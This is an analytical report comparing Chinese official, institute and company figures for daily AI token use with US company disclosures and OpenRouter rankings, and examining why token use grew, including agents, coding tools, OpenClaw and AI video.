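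State television published the number before CAICT did. It reported on 27 August that daily use was over 500 trillion tokens as of June, also without giving a source. CAICT may have supplied that figure, or both may have taken it from someone else, so the two reports can't be treated as independent evidence. On 17 November state television repeated "over 500 trillion" as the latest data, without giving the month. Between those two broadcasts, it had reported CCID's figure of 175 trillion, and the academy in Wuzhen had released its blue book with the figure of 140 trillion.

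The next table shows what each institute's total would mean if it continued the NDA's series from March. The growth rates are calculations.

| | CCID | CAICT |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day, June 2026 | over 175 trillion | about 500 trillion |
| Growth in three months | 25% | about 250% |
| Doubling time | 9.3 months | 1.6 months |
| Average monthly rise in daily use | 12 trillion | 120 trillion |

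If CCID's figure is right, growth slowed further in the spring, with the doubling time rising from about six months to more than nine. If CAICT's is right, the monthly increase suddenly became nine times as large as in early 2026. ByteDance's use grew by about 50% over the same three months, which is far from the growth that either figure implies.

### Why the institutes' totals differ

If CAICT's June count was "nearly four times" its December count, the December count was at least 125 trillion. A ratio of 3.5 would make it 143 trillion. That is about 1.25 to 1.4 times the official NDA figure of 100 trillion for the end of 2025. By June, CAICT's count was 2.9 times CCID's.

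A fixed difference in scope could explain the December gap but not the June one. If CAICT always counted 25% to 43% more than the official series, its June total would have been between 220 and 250 trillion.

A difference in dates doesn't explain the June gap either. At CAICT's rate of growth, daily use would take about four and a half months to rise from 175 trillion to 500 trillion tokens. CCID's June figure would therefore have to describe mid-February, before the month in which the NDA counted only 140 trillion.

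A type of use that CAICT includes and the official series leaves out could explain both gaps, if it was small in December and very large by June. The difference between the counts grew from between 25 and 43 trillion tokens a day to about 325 trillion, roughly 8 to 13 times as much.

Input that agents reread at every step could have grown that fast. The Paper's account has some indirect evidence for this. Of the models CAICT monitored, 95.7% could take at least 200,000 tokens of input at once, up more than 76 percentage points since the end of 2025, and 47.8% could take a million. An agent that has filled 200,000 tokens of context and takes ten more steps reads another 2 million tokens, nearly all of which it has read before. A count that includes reread input would therefore have grown faster than one that excludes it.

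AI video and resale could also explain the difference between the totals. CAICT compared the same four open models (DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi) on several outside platforms, and this kind of arrangement can lead to double counting. One of the totals may also be a poor estimate, which can't be ruled out without a method for either.

CAICT's own publications mix the two series. In August it was still using 140 trillion for March, according to *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (文, 2026). Combined with the October report, this would mean that use rose by at most 12% between December and March, then more than tripled by June. But ByteDance's growth was faster in the first of those quarters than in the second. The NDA's 140 trillion does not belong in a series with the 500 trillion for June. Steady growth between CAICT's own December and June levels would put March at about 250 to 270 trillion.

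### ByteDance against the national total

Tan Dai, the president of ByteDance's Volcano Engine, announced on 23 June that the Doubao models were handling over 180 trillion tokens a day, up from 120 billion in May 2024 (李, 2026, *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro*). That is more than CCID's June total for the whole country.

Tan also said that use had grown more than tenfold in a year, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Doubao's use was therefore no more than about 18 trillion tokens a day in June 2025. The December figure below comes from ByteDance's statement that use doubled in the three months to March.

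| Date | Doubao, tokens a day | National total | Doubao's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | up to 18 trillion | over 30 trillion (NDA) | up to 60% |
| December 2025 | about 60 trillion | 100 trillion (NDA) | 60% |
| March 2026 | over 120 trillion | over 140 trillion (NDA) | 86% |
| June 2026 | over 180 trillion | over 175 trillion (CCID) | 103% |

A share of 103% is impossible if both counts cover the same thing. The June row is further evidence that the official series leaves out part of what ByteDance counts, and it suggests that this part has been growing quickly. According to 杨, Tan attributed the growth up to March mainly to AI video and agents. Token counts for both depend heavily on the counting rules.

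The March row is less certain than it looks. On 25 March, the day after Liu Liehong's press conference, CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) put ByteDance's daily use at just over 100 trillion tokens. The 120 trillion figure came eight days later, and ByteDance described it as a level Doubao had passed during March, not an average for the month. Liu's figure covered only the first three weeks or so of March. If Doubao averaged about 100 trillion over those weeks, its share was 71%, and everyone else used 40 trillion, the same as in December. The two March figures can therefore both be right, but only if use outside ByteDance did not grow in the first quarter, and the June figures cannot be reconciled in a similar way.

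Tan said in June that growth showed no sign of slowing. He was right in absolute terms, since Doubao's daily token count rose by about 60 trillion in each of the two quarters, but the quarterly growth rate fell from 100% to 50%.

It is unclear who uses these tokens. Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*, took the March figure as a sign of explosive demand from businesses. 证券时报 reported that by June over 200 companies were each using more than 1 trillion tokens a year on Volcano Engine, twice as many companies as at the end of 2025. A trillion a year is 2.7 billion a day, so 200 companies at that threshold would together use 0.55 trillion a day, or 0.3% of Doubao's total. Either many of them use far more than the threshold, or most of Doubao's tokens come from somewhere else, such as ByteDance's own apps.

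### What businesses buy from public clouds

The market research firm IDC counts only the tokens that businesses use when their software calls a model through a public cloud. Its data suggest that, in 2025 at least, most of China's tokens came from other sources. Yanxia Lu, a research director at IDC, gives a total of 1,944 trillion tokens for 2025, up from 114 trillion in 2024. Daily use on IDC's definition rose from 1.6 trillion in January 2025 to 9.6 trillion at the end of December.

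IDC's December figure is about a tenth of the NDA's 100 trillion for the end of 2025. Volcano Engine had 49.5% of the market IDC measures in 2025, according to 证券时报. If its share in December was close to its share for the year, it handled about 4.8 trillion of those tokens a day that month, when Doubao's total was about 60 trillion. More than nine-tenths of Doubao's tokens would then have fallen outside IDC's definition. Business demand could have grown very quickly in early 2026, but it would have needed to grow more than twelvefold in three months to make up half of Doubao's March total.

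IDC's count also leaves out models that organisations run on their own machines, because it measures that market by customers' spending on software rather than by tokens. Lu writes that government bodies and traditional large companies still prefer to keep models in-house because of data security and compliance.

Unlike the NDA's 2025 figures, IDC's are consistent with each other. Yicai Global (2025) reported IDC's count for the first half of 2025 as 536.7 trillion, or 3 trillion a day. Subtracting that from the full-year total leaves about 1,407 trillion for the second half, or 7.6 trillion a day. Both daily averages are well within the range between the January and December levels.

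IDC's figure of 1.6 trillion for January 2025 covers only one part of the market, but it is higher than the "just over 1 trillion" that the NDA gave for all AI use in China at about that time. This is more evidence that the official figure for early 2025 was too low.

The other clue is how use grew during 2025. IDC's daily average for the year was 55% of its level at the end of December. The NDA's annual total of 21,100 trillion averages 58 trillion a day, or 58% of its year-end level. The annual total and the year-end figure are therefore consistent if all AI use grew along roughly the same curve as business use. In that case, the low daily figures for early and mid-2025 would be the mistaken ones. This weakens the earlier argument for scaling up the March figure, which assumed that the annual survey had wider coverage than the daily count. ByteDance's June total is a separate and stronger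 reason to think the official series is incomplete.

IDC's forecast is much less useful. Lu expects the business market to reach about 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026, an average of 110 trillion a day. To reach that average with steady exponential growth from 9.6 trillion, daily use would have to pass 400 trillion by the end of the year. That would be a rise of more than fortyfold, after a sixfold rise in 2025. Lu warns that IDC's long-range growth rates depend on several conditions, including enough computing power. In November state television reported that China could not make up its shortage of AI computing power in the short term.

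### Adding up the companies

There is less evidence for the other large companies. CnTechPost put Xiaomi's flagship model, MiMo, at over 1 trillion tokens a day in early April. Liu Feng, a Tencent executive, told state television that the company's Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times the token use of Hunyuan 2 in its first week, but this ratio can't be converted into a token count without a figure for Hunyuan 2. Alibaba and Baidu had 27% and 17% of the market measured by IDC in the first half of 2025, according to Yicai Global. Applying those shares to IDC's December level gives a rough figure for the business use of each.

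| Company | Tokens a day | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | over 120 trillion | March 2026 | All use of Doubao models, apparently including its own apps |
| Alibaba | about 2.6 trillion | December 2025 | Business use of its cloud (calculation) |
| Baidu | about 1.6 trillion | December 2025 | Business use of its cloud (calculation) |
| Xiaomi | over 1 trillion | April 2026 | MiMo, its flagship model |
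| Smaller clouds | about 0.7 trillion | December 2025 | Business use (calculation) |
| Sum | about 126 trillion | | |

The sum is 90% of the NDA's figure. The remaining 14 trillion would have to cover the consumer apps of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, the services of independent developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, all models on private machines, and three months of growth in business use. That seems too little, though the remainder would be a more plausible 34 trillion if Doubao averaged 100 trillion in the weeks Liu was describing. The sum shows that 140 trillion is the right order of magnitude and is more likely to be too low than too high.

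The national figure depends heavily on ByteDance's count. If a different counting method changed that count by 10%, the national total would move by 12 trillion tokens a day, more than all the business use that IDC found on China's public clouds in December.

In the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics article, Yang Wei, who teaches strategy at the business school CEIBS, argues that ByteDance's share undermines the common account of AI spreading evenly across industries. Yang instead sees one dominant company and one breakout use, AI-generated video. The point about concentration holds even if ByteDance's real share is nearer half than 86%, but the point about video is less secure because ByteDance's totals do not separate video from agents and chat. Yang adds that many Chinese companies are installing AI on their own machines, where public rankings of token use do not count it. A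 small share of the token count is therefore poor evidence that an industry uses little AI.

### A better estimate for March

ByteDance's 49.5% share of the cloud market gives another estimate of the national total. If the company had the same share of all token use, its 60 trillion tokens a day in December would imply about 120 trillion for the country, close to CAICT's figure for that month. Its 100 to 120 trillion in March would imply 200 to 240 trillion, and its 180 trillion in June would imply about 360 trillion, roughly midway between CCID's total and CAICT's.

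These results are probably somewhat high. ByteDance has a very popular chatbot and a large video business, so its share of all tokens is likely above its share of business use, and a higher share means a lower national total. If its share were 60%, the March range would be about 170 to 200 trillion. CAICT's December and June levels imply a higher total of 250 to 270 trillion.

A reasonable range for March is therefore 170 to 270 trillion tokens a day, if the total is meant to cover everything ByteDance counts. The NDA's 140 trillion could still be correct under a narrower definition.

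iiMedia's forecast for the whole of 2026, 111,799.5 trillion tokens, averages about 306 trillion a day. That is compatible with a March figure in this range and rapid growth afterwards, but it is a projection and adds little to the evidence.

### Which figure to quote

CAICT's figure of about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026 is the best one to quote for now. It has a named publisher and a date, and unlike CCID's 175 trillion, it is large enough to include ByteDance's own count. Anyone quoting it should give the month and add that CAICT's method is unclear and that CCID published a much lower total for the same month. State television broadcast the figure in November, but it is for June. Use has probably risen since June by an unknown amount.

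CAICT's own comparison, a nearly fourfold rise in the six months to June, is a safer measure of growth than the difference between 500 trillion and the blue book's 140 trillion, which is not sound evidence that use more than tripled in three months. ByteDance's 180 trillion is useful as a cautious minimum because the company was counting tokens from its own models, although some of those tokens may belong to users outside China.

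## How the figure compares with token use in the United States and worldwide

A fair comparison would set China's national total against another country's, but it is unclear whether any other government compiles one. Journalists and academics who have compared China with the United States cite no official US figure and rely instead on volumes that US companies disclose, or on a ranking from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account.

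### What US companies have disclosed

The companies report token use by the minute, month or year, so all the daily figures below are calculated from those numbers, using 1,440 minutes in a day and 31 days in a month. On the same basis, China's 140 trillion tokens a day is about 4.3 quadrillion (4,300 trillion) a month.

Google gives the broadest figure. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that in May 2026 the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces". That is about 103 trillion a day, and it appears to cover both Google's own products and its customers' software. The monthly total had grown about 330-fold from 9.7 trillion two years earlier, doubling every 2.9 months on average. The official Chinese series doubled every 2.6 months over a similar period, so growth on this scale is not peculiar to China.

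Google also reports how much customers use its models through APIs, the interfaces that let one company's software call another's. This use was more than 16 billion tokens a minute in late April, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*. It reached about 22 billion in July, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and nearly 32 billion in October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. It therefore doubled in six months, from about 23 trillion tokens a day to about 46 trillion.

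In May, API use was 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of Google's total. Most of the rest presumably came from products such as Search and the Gemini chatbot. A small but fast-growing share came from Google's internal AI developer tools, which went from half a trillion tokens a day in March to more than three trillion in May.

OpenAI's APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute at the end of March, The Stack reported. That is more than 21.6 trillion a day, up from about 8.6 trillion in October 2025, according to Yang Wei's article for the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Neither figure includes ChatGPT, which had over 900 million weekly users in March and may well use more tokens than the APIs.

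Microsoft's last total is much older. Foundry, its service for building AI applications, processed over 500 trillion tokens through its APIs in the year to June 2025, or about 1.4 trillion a day. Yang dates that total to the first half of 2025, which would double the daily rate, but Microsoft gives it for "this year" in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, meaning the financial year.

Since then the company has preferred to report how many large customers it has. In April Microsoft (2026) said that over 300 of them were on track to process more than a trillion tokens each on Foundry this year. Chief executive Satya Nadella gave no overall total in his opening remarks that day or in October (Microsoft, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

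The table lists the disclosures closest to March 2026. It includes OpenRouter, which handled 20.4 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 March, according to BestHub's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks*.

| | Tokens a day | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (NDA) | over 140 trillion | March 2026 | The whole country, with no published definition |
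| ByteDance | over 120 trillion | March 2026 | All use of Doubao models |
| Google, total | over 103 trillion | May 2026 | Its own products and customers' use, worldwide |
| Google, APIs | over 23 trillion | April 2026 | Customers' use only; part of Google's total |
| OpenAI, APIs | over 21.6 trillion | March 2026 | Customers' use only, without ChatGPT |
| OpenRouter | 2.9 trillion | March 2026 | Many companies' models, worldwide |
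| Microsoft Foundry | about 1.4 trillion | Year to June 2025 | Customers' use through APIs |

Adding the rows together could count some tokens twice. OpenRouter passes requests on to other companies, which may also count them, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

### One company against a country

Google's total is for May, so it needs a small downward adjustment for comparison with March. If the total grew steadily from May 2025 to May 2026, it would have been about 75 trillion tokens a day in March. If it instead grew in line with API use, it would have been about 87 trillion. On these estimates, Google alone was processing between half and two-thirds of the official figure for all of China.

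Google's token total does not measure American AI use, because its users are spread around the world. AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users. The United States has only about 340 million people, so at least 86% of those users must live elsewhere.

ByteDance is a better match for Google, because both companies run popular apps and sell access to their models. In March, ByteDance's Doubao handled 100 to 120 trillion tokens a day, more than Google's estimated 75 to 87 trillion. Business customers do not seem to explain the difference. Nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each used over a trillion tokens in the year to July, while ByteDance's cloud business had a little over 200 customers at that level in June.

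Google and OpenAI's APIs together processed roughly 97 to 109 trillion tokens a day in March. Other US services would have had to process another 31 to 43 trillion to match the 140 trillion figure for China. ChatGPT could have accounted for a good part of that, and the sum also excludes Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft's own products. US companies together quite likely processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day. It is much less certain that they processed more than China actually did, because the better estimate for China is 170 to 270 trillion.

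People in the United States would have to use 34 trillion tokens a day to match China's 100,000 per resident. If about a third of the tokens from Google and OpenAI's APIs went to users in the United States, those tokens alone were enough to reach that level. Neither company publishes the share that goes to US users.

The same disclosures give a minimum for world token use. China's 140 trillion, Google's total and OpenAI's APIs added up to around 240 trillion tokens a day in March. China's share was at most about 59% of world use, or 74% if Chinese use was 270 trillion. The true share must be lower, perhaps by a lot, because the minimum excludes ChatGPT and many other services.

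If CAICT's figure for June is right, China was processing 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly five times as much as Google was in May. That is possible, but differences in what the two counts include could account for a large part of the gap.

US totals are open to the same criticism as Chinese ones. When Google announced an earlier total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected that the number mostly reflected computing effort rather than real usage or practical value. For example, an AI summary above search results uses tokens even if no one reads it.

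### The claim that China overtook the United States

On 28 February 2026 CGTN reported, based on OpenRouter data, that Chinese models had passed their US rivals in "global token usage" for the first time. MiniMax's M2.5 led that week's ranking with about 1.7 trillion tokens, ahead of a Google model with 997 billion and a DeepSeek model with 798 billion.

Other writers soon put the ranking next to the official total, although the two measure different things. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, gave the 140 trillion figure and the OpenRouter result in consecutive sentences. Yang's conclusion combines them in one account of China overtaking the United States "in usage".

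OpenRouter publishes weekly rankings of models by the number of tokens they process on its platform. To compare countries, analysts add up the tokens by the nationality of the company that made each model, regardless of where the user is. A programmer in Ohio who uses DeepSeek through OpenRouter therefore adds to China's total. The totals exclude use outside OpenRouter, such as a student in Chengdu asking Doubao's app for help with homework.

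Yang says that many of those who choose Chinese models are overseas developers, and quotes Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, as saying that these models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies." US data centres can also host open Chinese models, so some of the tokens behind a Chinese lead on OpenRouter may be processed in the United States and reflect American AI use.

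OpenRouter is also small. Its 2.9 trillion tokens a day in March were about 1% of the minimum world total. Chinese models accounted for 7.36 trillion tokens that week, or 1.05 trillion a day. Even if all their users had been in China, that would be less than 1% of the NDA's figure. By May, Google's programmers were using more tokens in their internal tools than all of OpenRouter's customers had used in March.

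OpenRouter's traffic is also not a representative sample. Large customers of OpenAI or Google can buy from them directly, and a marketplace is most useful to developers who want to switch between models. US models had 3.03 trillion tokens in OpenRouter's country totals for the week of 30 March to 5 April, or 0.43 trillion a day. That is about 1% of what Google and OpenAI were handling through their own APIs. Programming makes up over half of OpenRouter's use, according to a study by the platform and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that Yang cites, and agents generate more than half of the output. Chatbots, search and video, which contribute heavily to Google's and ByteDance's totals, account for very little of OpenRouter's.

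### How large the lead was

The country totals are incomplete. OpenRouter handled 27 trillion tokens that week, of which 12.96 trillion went to Chinese models. Chinese and US models together account for 16 trillion, which leaves 11 trillion, or 41%, in neither country's total. If all of those had gone to US models, the United States would have been ahead with 14 trillion. That is an extreme case, but with so many tokens unassigned, the Chinese lead of more than four to one is unreliable.

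The missing tokens probably went to less popular models. A widely quoted Chinese share of 61% in February excludes such models, since Aigazine gives it as 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens for the ten most-used models. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) used a broader base, the nine largest vendors, and found a Chinese share of 52% in mid-April. The other 48% presumably went mostly to US companies, so Chinese models were only slightly ahead on that count.

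Yang reported that Chinese models had led for five consecutive weeks up to 5 April. In August, Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reported a 13-week lead up to 26 July, which would have started on 27 April. Unless the two counts used different methods, US models must have regained first place for at least one week in April.

Special offers can also affect the ranking. The consultancy Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in weekly volume to free access to two models, one from Tencent and one from the US chipmaker Nvidia. Sinolytics also puts Chinese models at more than four times the US volume. Even without such offers, low prices are a large part of Chinese models' appeal. CodeSOTA points out that a ranking by tokens understates companies whose tokens cost more.

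There are still good reasons to take the ranking seriously. Developers on OpenRouter can compare hundreds of models and switch suppliers easily, so their choices are a fair test of which models they find good enough for the price. Yang argues that the success of Chinese models is more than local because over five million developers worldwide use the platform. CodeSOTA found that Chinese model developers' share rose from 15% to 52% in a year, as their token volume grew 39-fold and the market it tracked grew 11-fold. A change that large is hard to explain by a few promotions or by how analysts group the models.

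The evidence supports the narrower claim that Chinese models became more popular than US models among developers who use OpenRouter. Xinhua reported that by late July the five most-used models on the platform were all Chinese. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund's analysis for the research firm Sacra, puts Chinese open models at more than half of all use that month. It also describes their share in March as a small fraction, which does not fit BestHub's figures, where Chinese models already had 36% of the total.

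Asplund says that OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled between March and July, which would bring it to a little over 8 trillion a day. Google's APIs were handling about four times as much.

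## Why token use grew faster than the number of users

China's 140 trillion tokens a day come to about 230,000 for each of the 602 million generative AI users counted at the end of 2025. That is about 170,000 words of English, or 12 hours of reading at 240 words a minute. Hardly anyone reads or types that much in a day. The average for June is even higher, at about 700,000 tokens a day per user, based on CAICT's figure of 500 trillion tokens a day and the more than 700 million users that *Libro azul de Wuzhen* gives for the end of that month.

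New users explain little of the growth. Even if the number of users grew tenfold, use per user must have grown about 140-fold. If every user had always used 230,000 tokens a day, the 100 billion tokens a day of early 2024 would have served only 430,000 people. Each would have needed hundreds of exchanges a day, because a typical chatbot exchange was then only a few hundred Chinese characters long, as estimated by Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, in The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026).

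Li says an exchange grew to about 10,000 tokens as reasoning models spread, and to more than 50,000 in 2026. A rise from a few hundred characters to 50,000 tokens is more than a hundredfold, so longer exchanges could account for most of the increase in tokens per user. But this is one executive's estimate, and his company's customers probably send longer requests than ordinary chatbot users.

### The explanations on offer

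Liu Liehong told the March press conference that AI applications were advancing from systems that can hold a conversation to agents that can decide and act, according to 陈's report for state television. Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, similarly told Global Times that the surge was an inevitable result of AI moving from "chatting" to "working". He said that planning a three-day business trip, with flights, hotels and meals, could take 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as many tokens as a simple question.

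Zheng's range is wide, but it shows how agents can use most of the tokens while most people still use AI to chat. If an agent task takes 100 times as many tokens as a question, agents use half of all tokens once they make up 1% of requests. At 10 times as many, they reach half at about 9% of requests, and at 1,000 times, at only 0.1%.

The industry analyst Liu Dingding gave a broader explanation on the day the blue book came out. He said people were using AI more often and for harder tasks, and that making a short drama could take far more tokens than writing an article. None of the three gave a figure for how much any one use contributed.

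The table shows how much of each activity would use 14 trillion tokens a day, a tenth of the official March figure. The agent task is the earlier 30-step example, and the video row uses the Guiyang producer's estimate. Except for Li's figure of 10,000 tokens, the chat and drama sizes are assumptions.

| Activity | Tokens each | Needed for 14 trillion a day |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat exchange | 1,000 | 14 billion, or 23 per user |
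| Exchange with a reasoning model | 10,000 | 1.4 billion, or 2.3 per user |
| 30-step agent task | 597,000 | 23 million |
| Minute of 1080p AI video | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| AI short drama (100 minutes, ten takes of everything) | 3 billion | 4,700 |

### Growth before 2026

According to the official series, daily token use had risen 1,000-fold by the end of 2025. That increase accounts for about ten of the ten and a half doublings up to March 2026, so most of the proportional growth must have causes that predate the agent and video booms of early 2026.

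Falling prices may be one reason. When tokens are cheap, a company can afford to put a model in a free app, and a programmer has less reason to keep requests short. Sacra's *Doubao as ByteDance's AI Moat* reports that ByteDance cut prices aggressively, in some cases to as little as $0.02 per million tokens. At that price, 230,000 tokens cost about half a US cent. Doubao's use rose from 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 to over 500 billion in July, but Doubao had only just launched, so the rise is weak evidence of the effect of price. Price cuts can't explain the growth in 2026, when prices were rising again, according to CAICT.

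There is better evidence that reasoning models increased token use. *AI Agent开发平台、模型、应用现状与发展趋势*, by Guosen Securities analysts Zhang and Liu (2025), attributes the rapid rise in early 2025 to new models that reasoned at length and accepted longer inputs. Figures from ByteDance's cloud business, however, suggest that reasoning had a fairly small effect among its business customers. According to *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿* (datayuan, 2025), the cloud business said in October 2025 that deep-thinking mode made up only 18% of use because it was slower and cost more.

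The company also introduced a low-thinking setting, which cut output tokens by 77.5% compared with the old mode, so the old mode produced about 4.4 times as much output. If an ordinary answer is about as long as one on the low setting, using the old mode for 18% of requests would raise total output by roughly 60%. That is far less than the 100-fold rise in the official count that year, though users of free chatbots may have turned reasoning on more often.

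The evidence on longer inputs comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. According to Buteau's summary in *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*, programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens, while inputs for most other uses have stayed fairly short. Longer inputs are therefore largely a result of coding tools, at least on OpenRouter. The subject labels are rough, because the software that assigned them processed only about 0.25% of requests and only the first 1,000 characters of each.

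OpenRouter is also a poor guide to China. American users make up 47% of its users and Chinese developers only 6%, according to 新华网.

### AI inside apps and company systems

ByteDance's own activity was the largest identifiable source of tokens at the end of 2025. In December, Doubao tokens outside IDC's business cloud market made up more than half the official national total. They came mostly from ByteDance's apps and internal work, or from other uses that IDC doesn't count. Zhang and Liu had likewise concluded in September that companies' internal uses still accounted for most inference.

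AI built into an app can use tokens without anyone opening a chatbot. A search page can generate a summary for every query, and a shopping app can rewrite product descriptions or answer buyers' questions. Sacra describes how ByteDance connected Doubao to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, so that users can make images, sound and video and post them straight to their feeds. Built-in AI features could plausibly explain much of the growth up to the end of 2025, but ByteDance does not divide its token total between the chatbot, other apps and its own staff, and no token counts for Chinese search or shopping services seem to be public.

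Office software has slightly better figures. Tencent executive Tang Daosheng (汤道生) linked national growth to AI applications and gave the company's WorkBuddy as an example, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026), but he did not say how many tokens WorkBuddy uses. The livestream host sold 100,000 subscriptions to Alibaba's office tool QwenWork, each with 20 million tokens a month. It would take 21 million such subscriptions, all used in full, to reach 14 trillion tokens a day, a tenth of the blue book's figure.

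Companies also run models over large batches of records, such as contracts or customer complaints, with nobody waiting for an answer. Batch work on public clouds could have made up at most roughly a tenth of the official total in December, because IDC's count of all business use of those clouds, including agents and coding tools, was about that size. Batch work on private machines would add to this, but nobody has published a figure for it.

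Some of the growth comes from more work of the same kind. The Guizhou data company mentioned earlier increased its token use from under 3 billion a day in January to nearly 12 billion in April, while its orders rose from under 70,000 to over 280,000, according to Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026). Both figures rose about fourfold, so tokens per order hardly changed.

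### Agents, coding tools and OpenClaw

*Token驱动智能经济研究报告* (China Academy of Industrial Internet, 2026) says that an agent's token use grows exponentially over a long task. In the formula given earlier, token use grows with the square of the number of steps, which is slower than exponential growth but still steep.

In early 2026 many Chinese users tried their first such agent, OpenClaw, which they call the "lobster". It is free software, started by the programmer Peter Steinberger, that runs on a person's own device and can use files, a browser and email. Technology companies held workshops to help people install it, and in March Tencent launched ClawBot, which lets WeChat users send OpenClaw instructions as if messaging a contact. Local governments offered subsidies to "one-person companies" building agent businesses, while the authorities in Beijing warned of security weaknesses, as Gordon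 reported.

ByteDance also made its own version, ArkClaw, which connects to the office app Feishu within seconds, according to 杨. Its cloud business worked with Steinberger on a Chinese mirror of ClawHub, OpenClaw's library of add-ons, Cheng reported.

Relatively few heavy users could affect the national count. A single copy of OpenClaw can call a model hundreds or thousands of times a day, according to Tiger Brokers' *Can the "Lobster" Frenzy and "Token" Explosion Propel China's "BAT" Stocks?* (2026). The earlier 30-step example averages about 20,000 tokens a call, so 1,000 calls would use 20 million tokens. At that rate, 2 million copies would use 40 trillion tokens a day, as much as the official increase between December and March. At 300 calls a day each, it would take nearly 7 million copies. There seems to be no published count of active copies in China to compare with either number.

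The measured figure is far smaller. Bao (2026) reports that OpenClaw used 7.63 trillion tokens on OpenRouter between 5 February and 5 March, or about 0.27 trillion a day worldwide. This leaves out much of the use in China, where users could connect OpenClaw directly to a Chinese provider. *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week* (Li, 2026) attributes the late-March surge to OpenClaw, but its evidence is OpenRouter totals for Chinese and US models, which do not separate agents from other uses.

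In July, agent and coding apps made up 19% of the apps on OpenRouter and used 81.2% of the tokens, according to a broker's report cited in CFi.CN's *中国AI模型份额暴增至61.5% Agent需求成新引擎* (2026). PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026) reports that agents on the platform were using nearly five times as many tokens as human users, and that more than 85% of agents' tokens were cached input.

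PPC Land's two figures imply that about 70% of all tokens on the platform were text that agents had sent before. Without that text, agents would have used about three-quarters as many tokens as human users. Agents therefore raise token counts enormously, but much of the increase comes from processing the same text again.

A study by OpenAI and three US universities avoids this problem by counting only output tokens. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, produced 63% of the output tokens that outside organisations generated with Codex and ChatGPT, although only about 17% of active users at those organisations used it. Among individual users, Codex's share of output was 16.5%. A fairly small group of workers can therefore generate most of an organisation's tokens, even when the text that agents reread isn't counted. OpenAI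 does not offer its services in mainland China, so these shares may not apply there.

### AI video and short dramas

Tan Dai of ByteDance credited AI video, as well as agents, with Doubao's growth up to March. Most use of Seedance 2.0, the company's newest video model, probably came from ByteDance's own apps and selected testers during that period, because ByteDance didn't open the model's API to business customers for public testing until April.

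Short dramas, a popular example, probably account for a small part of the total, although Liu Dingding is right that a drama uses far more tokens than an article. Chinese platforms released roughly 470 new ones a day in January, according to Gordon. AI tools can make one in under five days for about 100,000 yuan ($14,600), a tenth of the usual cost. Even if all 470 had been AI-made, at 3 billion tokens each they would have used 1.4 trillion tokens a day, or 1% of the March figure.

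Clips that ordinary people make could matter much more. Sixty million ten-second clips a day would total the 10 million minutes in the earlier example, or 30 trillion tokens. Doubao had 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday in February, so that number is conceivable, though most of them would have to make a clip every day. Yang Wei could be right about video, but no published count of clips supports the claim.

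### Testing the official explanation

Liu Liehong's account of a move from chat to agents doesn't fit well with the timing of the growth. In October 2025, datayuan reported, Tan said complex business agents were still maturing. By then Doubao was already handling 30 trillion tokens a day, about 250 times its level in May 2024. In June 2026 Tan said that models become useful for real work only after they pass a certain quality threshold. According to Huanqiu, he said the first to pass it were Seedance 2.0 in video and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in coding and agent work. Both models came out in early 2026, when the official total had already reached 100 trillion tokens a day.

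Agents could still explain much of the growth between December and March. Daily use rose only 40%, from 100 trillion tokens to 140 trillion, but that increase makes up 29% of the March total. Liu's explanation is more convincing for those months than for the thousandfold rise he was describing.

A breakdown of tokens by use could show whether Liu is right. The large platforms would need to report chat, agents, coding, video, built-in features and batch work separately for early 2025, the end of 2025 and March 2026, with cached input listed on its own. If Liu is right, agents should account for most of the increase even when cached input is excluded. He is wrong if most of it came from video or built-in features.

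Such a breakdown is technically feasible. OpenRouter's records show whether a request had access to outside tools, a sign of agent use, and Aubakirova and colleagues analysed those records without seeing any users' text. But none of the NDA, CAICT, CCID and ByteDance appears to have published one for China. According to TechNode, a July television programme featuring Wei Liang of CAICT also linked the rise to agents, on the grounds that one instruction can trigger several model calls, but this doesn't show how much of the rise came from agents.

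The China Academy of Industrial Internet reports that businesses mostly see a total on the platform's bill and can't trace their tokens to particular lines of business. The platforms are better placed to break down token use, because they run the models and know which of their own products sent each request.

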